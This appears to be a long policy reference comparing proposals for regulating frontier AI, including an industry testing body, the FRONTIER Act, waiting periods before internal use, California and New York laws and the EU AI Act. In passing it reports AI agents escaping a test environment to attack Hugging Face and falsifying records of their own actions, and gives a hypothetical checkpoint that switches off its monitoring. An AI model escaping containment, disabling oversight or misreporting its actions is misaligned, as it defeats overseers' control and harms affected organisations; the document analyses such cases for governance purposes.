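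The body would oversee any developer whose model scores above set thresholds on benchmarks the body chooses, regardless of the model's country of origin or whether its weights are public. This would cover capable models trained with little computing power, which a threshold based on computing power would miss. But a developer could tune a model to score just below the benchmark threshold.

The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and would look for agents that deceive or try to get around their safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the first ones. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise train their models on the answers.

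At first, companies would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in the federal review. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The plan's only sanction is exclusion from the American market. It does not mention fines, which FINRA can impose. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

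The added delay might be small. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a survey of test periods by the blogger miclchen, notes that METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. A 30-day review that began when METR got access would have delayed the release by about two days. Any longer delay would make users wait for the model, and the companies would pay for the testing.

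This kind of review could catch faults like the one SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra but, like the federal review, it would miss harm from models that a company never releases. It also would not prevent the theft of a model's weights before release, a danger that METR raised in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025).

Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, whose companies the plan would regulate, both praised it, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Peers also reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called it "well reasoned". Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

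Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing how to create one in mid-September. That same week, Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models. The White House Accord, which followed two weeks later, did not create such a body.

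Hassabis and Amodei disagree about who should have the final say over a model's release. Amodei wants a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the day it opens, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains. The body Hassabis proposes could start sooner because it doesn't need a new law, but until its tests become compulsory, a company could fail them and release its model anyway. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She said those tools include a duty to fix what the testers find.

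### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could create such duties. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Earlier that week, OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system's escape from its test environment as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

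The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It groups developers into tiers by their size over the previous three years, and larger developers must meet the duties of their own tier and every tier below it.

| Developer | Size over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, and tell the government of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
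| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. The verifier, licensed by a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This test resembles the reasoning in this reference's simple model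 of testing and has the same weakness. A developer that expects its model to cure major diseases can use that expectation to justify a great deal of risk.

After each report, the company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven days to judge whether that is enough. If the verifier found that a catastrophe may be imminent, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company would get written reasons and could demand a hearing. Anthropic got less than this when the government cut off Fable 5.

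Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Most other violations carry a maximum penalty of $1 million a day each. Anthropic took in $1 million every eight minutes in its third quarter, so the ordinary penalties would be a small expense for a company of its size.

The bill normally adds no delay, because a developer could publish the required report and release its model at the same time. The verifier's regular reports would also lag behind the models, which now come out every few weeks. If the verifier determines that a new capability has undermined its earlier conclusions, it must issue an extra report within a week, but the company does not have to hold the model back while the verifier decides.

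The bill's strength is that the verifier could see a company's unredacted records and question its staff. The verifier's work would also cover models that customers never use. At OpenAI in June, a verifier might have asked why agents in a supposedly sealed test were reaching the internet. The duty to report incidents would have helped less, because the 72-hour deadline starts only when the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and OpenAI was slow to find out. The bill's definition of catastrophe excludes smaller harms, so a chatbot that flatters its users would still pass the verifier's review.

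King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising so far on the risks of frontier AI. He likes that it licenses verifiers and leaves technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon go out of date. ArcaMax reported in June that the trade group NetChoice had objected to the "aggressive audit" rules in an earlier draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, objected in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations and that the bill would override state safeguards.

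OpenAI backed the bill on 15 September, according to a Politico report that Rubio-Licht cites. It had already supported a national law in June, when it published a blueprint for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that blueprint clause by clause. The bill also suits the company's interests. It would replace several state rules with one national standard, impose the same inspections on OpenAI's largest rivals, and leave its release schedule unchanged. Three days before backing the bill, OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators, so it had already partly accepted the main new duty.

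In early September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

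The bill would also be slow to take effect. The government would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire one. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first licence was issued as soon as the rules were ready, a company could wait until the middle of 2028 to hire a verifier. Amodei's time frame for a swarm of agents that could take over the internet ends earlier, in September 2027.

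### Ten days before internal use

Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes a much simpler rule. During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, or versions of the unfinished model. Before using a checkpoint internally for anything but safety testing, the developer would have to file its hash with an auditor and wait a set number of days. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, so the auditor never needs to hold the weights themselves. Because changing even one weight gives a different hash, a company can't file the hash of a weak model and then use a strong one.

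The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because Wang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many agents work together or one agent works for a long time. It would apply once any checkpoint in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Models below a minimum level of ability would be exempt.

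Suppose the wait is ten days and a company files checkpoint A on 1 March. Training can continue while the company's testers work, because Wang does not count further training as internal use. On 8 March the testers find that A sometimes switches off its monitoring. The company retrains the model to fix this and files the repaired version, checkpoint B, on 9 March. It may use A for ordinary work from 11 March but must wait until 19 March to use B. With a 90-day wait, the dates would be 30 May and 7 June.

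Suppose the company uses A anyway, and on 12 March agents running on A break into another firm's computers. B would be good at finding these agents, but its test period has a week left. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named checkpoint for one incident, so the company could use B immediately to find the agents, but not to write its own software. The legislature or standards body in charge would then confirm or revoke the permission within a set time.

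The example also shows that the rule would reward the company for leaving the fault alone, because it could use the faulty A eight days before the repaired B. Wang mentions a possible fix, counting the test period from any earlier checkpoint that is similar enough to the final one, but somebody would have to decide what counts as similar enough.

Ten days is also short by existing standards. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, according to miclchen. If testers can find half of all serious flaws in two weeks, as in the starting case of the simple model, they would find about 39% in ten days and 99% in ninety. If the flaws are harder to find and testers catch only 1% of the remaining ones each day, they would find about 10% in ten days and 59% in ninety. After the minimum period,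 the company could still go ahead with a model that had done badly, because the period doesn't by itself require a pass.

The rule could catch faults before a model starts writing the company's software or helping to train its successor, where hidden faults might spread furthest. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because those agents were taking a safety test, the only use Wang allows from the first day. A company could also evade the rule by calling ordinary research a safety test, or by running an unfiled model on computers the auditor does not know about. To prevent such hidden runs, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how much computing power they use for AI research, for safety research and for customers, and outside auditors to check the reports. He argues that nearly every restriction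 on AI research, including delays to internal use, depends on these audited reports.

The burden would fall mostly on the company's own researchers, who would have to use an older model, but it would probably be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added such waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In their forecasts, a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delays were modest because research continued with the best approved model, which was only slightly behind. Lifland gave shorter delays for Anthropic's measures, probably because those estimates were for an earlier milestone, the automation of AI research. By either estimate, a ten-day rule would hardly slow the race, so its value would depend on what the testers found.

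### A nine-month lag

The AI Futures Project has itself suggested a much longer delay, as one of several tentative ideas. For AI research, companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. A developer that finished training a model on 1 March could not use it to help build its successors until 1 December, but could use it for other work in the meantime. Wang's rule is broader, covering all internal work except safety testing, but her longest wait is a third as long.

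A nine-month lag would give a company evidence that no short test can provide. If the company released the model during that time, millions of people would have used it before it did any AI research. METR has relied on a record of use, over much shorter periods, when judging Anthropic's models. A company might try to get around the lag by heavily retraining an old model and claiming it was the same model, so the rule would need to limit later training.

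A nine-month wait could erase the whole American lead over China. American researchers could be limited to models no better than the best Chinese ones, while their Chinese competitors used whatever they liked. The AI Futures Project responds that Chinese companies would also have less to copy or steal, but that would probably offset only part of the loss.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes replacing a fixed test period with a rule that companies may use only publicly released models for their own research. He thinks the gap between what companies use and what the public can see makes the race worse. The rule is easy to check, but it would give a company a strong reason to release a model early. Under it, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview in its own research without first releasing it to the public, which the company considered too dangerous. AI Futures Notes'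 *Beware delaying public deployment* raises the same concern about the gap, but argues that anyone who delays public release should also delay development and internal use.

### Regulatory capture

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they are supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture. The testing body Hassabis proposes is clearly at risk of this, because the companies would pay for it, help write its first tests and sit on its board. They might make the tests too easy for themselves or too expensive for newcomers.

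Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority, federal oversight and, in time, tests that the companies have never seen. These are real protections, but he does not say who would appoint the independent members, who would have little independence if the companies chose them. His case for industry funding is stronger, because a body with its own income would be harder for politicians to weaken than the government's testing centre has been.

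Under the FRONTIER Act, each company picks and pays its own verifier, so a lenient one might win more business. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. They must also send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't ask for a more favourable draft. A verifier loses its licence if models it has approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Accenture would probably struggle to qualify because of its close business ties to Anthropic.

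But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without some such protection, but it could leave victims of a careless inspection unable to recover anything from the inspector. If the government assigned verifiers and paid them from a common fund, they would have much less temptation to be lenient.

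### Smaller developers

Inspections cost roughly the same whatever a company earns. A hypothetical cost of $20 million a year would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but 40% of the revenue of a company earning $50 million. Large companies can therefore welcome an inspection rule even though it burdens them too.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this objection better than the other proposals, because its costly duties begin only at a size that few companies reach. Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, says it spares "the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem". But it may spare too many developers, because a developer counts as large only if it passes both the spending and the revenue thresholds. A laboratory with rich backers could spend $20 billion on a model, use it only for its own research, sell nothing, and never need an auditor or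 a verifier. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if better algorithms made it possible to build dangerous models with less than 10²⁶ operations.

Hassabis's plan has no such gap, since it goes by what a model can do, but it gives small companies no relief. A start-up whose model reached the frontier would face the same 30-day review as Google, with fewer other products to bring in revenue during the wait. Hassabis told Axios that the "frontier" label would bring prestige, but lower fees and a guaranteed place in the queue would be more help to a company running out of money.

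A test before release is most valuable for models with published weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards, though their developers might object most to a wait. The test is also hardest to enforce for these models. American cloud companies could refuse to host a foreign model that had failed, but an attacker could still download it from a server abroad. In July, Hassabis warned that within 18 months open models could have dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear capabilities beyond any government's control. If he is right, a test required only for the American market would come too late for some of these models.

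## State laws in California and New York and the push to override them

The FRONTIER Act would override safety laws that several states have passed. California's law for frontier models took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's takes effect a year later, and Illinois passed a third in July 2026. California passed its law only by giving up most of a stricter bill, and New York made a similar compromise. President Trump and members of both parties in Congress have since tried to override these laws.

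### The bill California's governor vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers of advanced models write protocols for preventing catastrophes and submit them to the attorney general. The attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model under its direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have needed a way to switch such models off. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the bill would have required yearly outside audits.

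Liability would have given developers a reason to test for longer. In the simple model of testing, which uses invented numbers, raising the developer's share of the harm from a fifth to a half lengthens the test period that is best for the developer from zero to 18 days. The expected total cost falls from $500 million to about $292 million. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets and insurance, so liability does least to deter the largest accidents, which the bill was meant to prevent.

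OpenAI and other large technology companies argued that the bill would hold back the AI economy. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", and some technology leaders called them "science fiction".

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he pointed out that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill:

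- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- It applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, without considering whether anyone used the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

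The complaint about size is a reason to cover more models, and the law Newsom signed a year later also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The complaint about uses makes sense for a model that screens job applicants, but a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous however most customers use it. The lack of evidence was a better reason for caution in 2024, before agents had broken into other companies' systems. Even so, the bill required less of developers than its critics suggested. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

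### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Those three duties survived in SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law's heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them.

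The law partly covers internal deployment. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public does not see these summaries.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers*. Whistleblowers can sue an employer that violates their rights and recover their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

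SB 53 left out the requirements for an off switch and outside audits, as well as the attorney general's power to hold developers liable for harm. The audit requirement was the last of the three to be dropped. An earlier version of the bill required annual audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

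OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. This would have spared companies duplicate work. But the federal testing centre has since lost influence and stopped publishing its research, so California might never have seen the results of the tests it relied on.

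### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill that Assemblyman Alex Bores introduced required outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing it. The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model if they determined that it would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*.

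Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. In her memorandum, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version, which drops the ban on dangerous releases, on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking California's law in many respects.

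The two laws now require mostly the same things, including published frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk. They differ mainly in how each state enforces its law.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
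| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which large developers pay for |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblowers | Protection and a right to sue | No equivalent section |
| Keeping rules current | A state department recommends changes every year | The regulator can add reporting duties itself |

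New York's law is probably the stronger of the two in the long run, because it has a regulator with its own income and the power to write rules. If a reporting duty misses something important, the regulator can extend it without waiting for another bill. But New York has no equivalent to California's whistleblower protection, which matters a great deal for internal deployment, where employees may be the only people who know that something has gone wrong.

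Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Its law, signed on 6 July 2026, was the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits do not begin until 2028.

### Why neither law sets a test that a model must pass

Under both laws, a company must disclose how it tested a model, but it can release the model whatever the results, as long as it follows its own framework. It can publish the transparency report on the day of release, so neither law requires a waiting period.

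Legislators presented disclosure as a first step. New York's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, finds that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or complete enough to protect the public. *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that the legislature wanted more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers taking "due care".

A pass mark for safety tests would have been hard to write well. There is no agreed measure of "unreasonable risk", and a fixed score on a particular test would soon go out of date. Legislators would also have given official approval to weak evidence, which could create the same false sense of security that worried Newsom. A pass mark would have been politically difficult too, because both governors had each refused to accept a bill with stronger duties as written.

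The states rely on companies' own promises instead. A company that breaks its framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, can face a penalty. This gives published promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is easier to obey than a strict one. A company can also weaken a strict framework, though in New York it will have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause under such a rule, because it announced the change and gave its reasons.

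The penalties are also small. If a day of delay costs $5 million, as in the simple model, a company that skipped a promised 32-day test would save $160 million and risk a $1 million penalty for a first violation. Bad publicity and later lawsuits would probably deter it more than the penalty.

### California's first year

The first public accusation came within weeks, when a watchdog group said OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, Fortune (2026) reported in February. Sam Altman had said the model was OpenAI's first to reach the High category for cybersecurity, which triggers extra safeguards under the company's framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". Before SB 53, a dispute over whether a company had followed its own framework would have had no legal consequences.

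The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law covers a short list of incidents, such as physical injury or dangerously deceptive behaviour outside an evaluation.

New York's list is similar. An incident counts if it involves one of the following:

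- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, such as an autonomous cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

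The agents injured nobody and did no known damage on that scale. Some falsified records of their own actions, but a regulator would have had to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A similar attack in 2027 might therefore go unreported in New York too.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI thought the bill's audits and safety duties could have helped prevent such incidents. An audit might have revealed that OpenAI was running dangerous tests without its usual monitors. But a yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that developed between May and July, so the duty to take precautions would probably have mattered more. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

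On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, this was the first such request from a major AI laboratory. It came in the final days of the legislative session, which left lawmakers little time to act. The proposed definition of that conduct would have fitted the Hugging Face attack well, but it might miss an agent that destroyed another company's data without reading it.

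The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has mostly used other powers. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with Californian law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The cover page of the complaint he filed in November cites older state laws, not SB 53. Those laws let him seek much more than a penalty for a missing report.

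It is still hard to say how well companies comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state will not publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports until 2027. No public figures exist for the cost of compliance, so claims that the law is cheap or ruinous are guesses. If a company needed ten extra people at $300,000 each, it would spend $3 million a year, or at most 0.6% of revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold.

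### From a moratorium to a federal bill

The campaign to override state laws began before SB 53 passed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Dario Amodei and others opposed the moratorium. A compromise to shorten it to five years failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

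President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. He argued in the order for one standard instead of "50 discordant State ones". But a president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed a court or Congress to override it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

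Congress has considered several ways to override state laws in 2026. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours even though Trahan is a Democrat, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

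A Senate draft from September went much further in both directions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to override state AI laws while placing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models. California gave up its attempt to make developers answerable for harm, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials block a release. A state whose law was overridden by this bill could therefore end up with stronger protection.

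Congress has passed none of these bills, and any that remain will lapse in early January.

### One national rule or several

A frontier model reaches customers in every state on the same day, which is an obvious reason to regulate it nationally. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, and developers already face two deadlines for reporting the same incident. In theory, each of the fifty states could define a frontier model differently. Small companies would suffer most, because they have fewer lawyers to keep track of the differences.

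This argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a de facto national standard. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and it can use the same safety framework in several states. Small companies are largely exempt. In New York, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still publish basic information and report incidents, but civil penalties apply only to large developers.

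The patchwork is a more serious problem for laws about particular uses of AI. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI bills in the month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Frontier laws could also diverge as New York's regulator adds rules and other states copy Illinois's audits. But Congress does not have to suspend the laws that already agree in order to prevent future conflicts.

The main argument against preemption is that it may remove state rules without replacing them. The lack of a safety standard for frontier models was a decisive weakness of the 2025 moratorium. The Californian members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 could say in 2024 that safety was a federal matter, but two years later there was still no comprehensive federal law. Newsom had written in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act.

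The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft do offer federal duties in exchange for overriding state laws, so the objection to them is more about how strong those duties are and when they begin. If Congress overrode state laws immediately but phased in the federal duties over a year or more, developers would have fewer obligations in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect. It could also set a minimum standard and let states go beyond it, though companies would then lose some of the uniformity they want.

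Congress has also drawn heavily on state laws in its drafting. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold, reporting deadline and scale of harm for a catastrophe as New York's law. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Calvin thought it looked "kinda like normal federalism". If the moratorium had passed in 2025, Congress would have had no state laws of this kind in force to learn from, and the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed in SB 53 might have appeared first in a federal law.

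New York's law can also reduce duplicate reporting without federal preemption. Its regulator can accept a report made under a federal rule in place of a state report if the federal requirements are at least equivalent and the company sends New York a copy. If the federal rule later becomes weaker, the regulator must withdraw this permission, and companies must again report under the state's rules.

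## The European Union's AI Act and the decision to postpone parts of it

The European Union already has a single set of AI rules, while Congress is still debating one. The EU's AI Act entered into force in all 27 member states on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to take effect in stages until August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed by a year or more the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding whom to hire or who gets a loan. It left the duties for frontier models unchanged.

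### Rules for models and rules for uses

Companies that build general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, must document them and respect copyright. They have heavier duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists these as managing risk, evaluating the model, protecting it against cyberattacks and reporting serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in Europe, wherever it is based.

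Whether the high-risk rules apply to a system depends on what it is for. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it runs on a small, cheap model. The company that sells it must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL also lists credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure as high-risk areas. Similar rules cover AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

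Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI must assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and the software firm must check whether the tool discriminates against older applicants. Postponing the software firm's duty does not shorten OpenAI's tests.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act describes the duties for the most capable models in general terms, and a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives the details. A company can sign the Code or show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", so signing does not prove compliance.

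The Code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model, and sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model in Europe. It can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim one on time. The office does not have to approve the report, so a company can send it and launch the model on the same day.

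Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Both exceptions are sensible, because some new models barely differ from the last and there are few good evaluators. But the company is the first to judge whether either exception applies.

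SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 business days, while the Code suggests 20 for most evaluations. That is not necessarily a breach, because OpenAI's own tests also count, but similar outside tests could take about a week longer if the AI Office insisted on the guideline.

Companies must monitor their models after release, give outside evaluators access to help with this, and normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadline runs from when the company has good reason to suspect its model was involved, so the nine days when OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack would not have counted against it. The Code is still broader than California's law because it covers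 security breaches. California's law relies mostly on disclosure and did not require a report of that attack.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first signatories of the Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that it said went beyond the Act. The first list included no Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act, but the AI Office has to assess separately whether their own methods are good enough.

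### How competitiveness became the reason for delay

In September 2024, weeks after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness at the Commission's request. He warned that overlapping digital rules, including the AI Act and data protection law, were holding back European companies, particularly small ones. He also noted that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States.

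In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, Mistral and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause on both the duties for general-purpose models, due to begin that August, and the high-risk rules, due a year later. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be no pause. Mistral signed the Code the same month, and the duties for models began on time in August. In September, Draghi asked for a narrower pause, covering only the high-risk rules, until their drawbacks were better understood.

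The European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act on 19 November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission tied the proposal to its programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. A more practical reason was that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study of the Act's practical problems, also found that work on the standards was slow. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported.

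The practical argument is the stronger one. A company that wants to comply with a rule on accuracy or human oversight needs to know what will satisfy an inspector, and without standards it has to guess. Large companies can hire lawyers to help, which gives them an advantage over the small firms that Draghi worried about. However, this argument supports waiting until the standards exist, and it would apply even if the rules had no effect on Europe's competitiveness.

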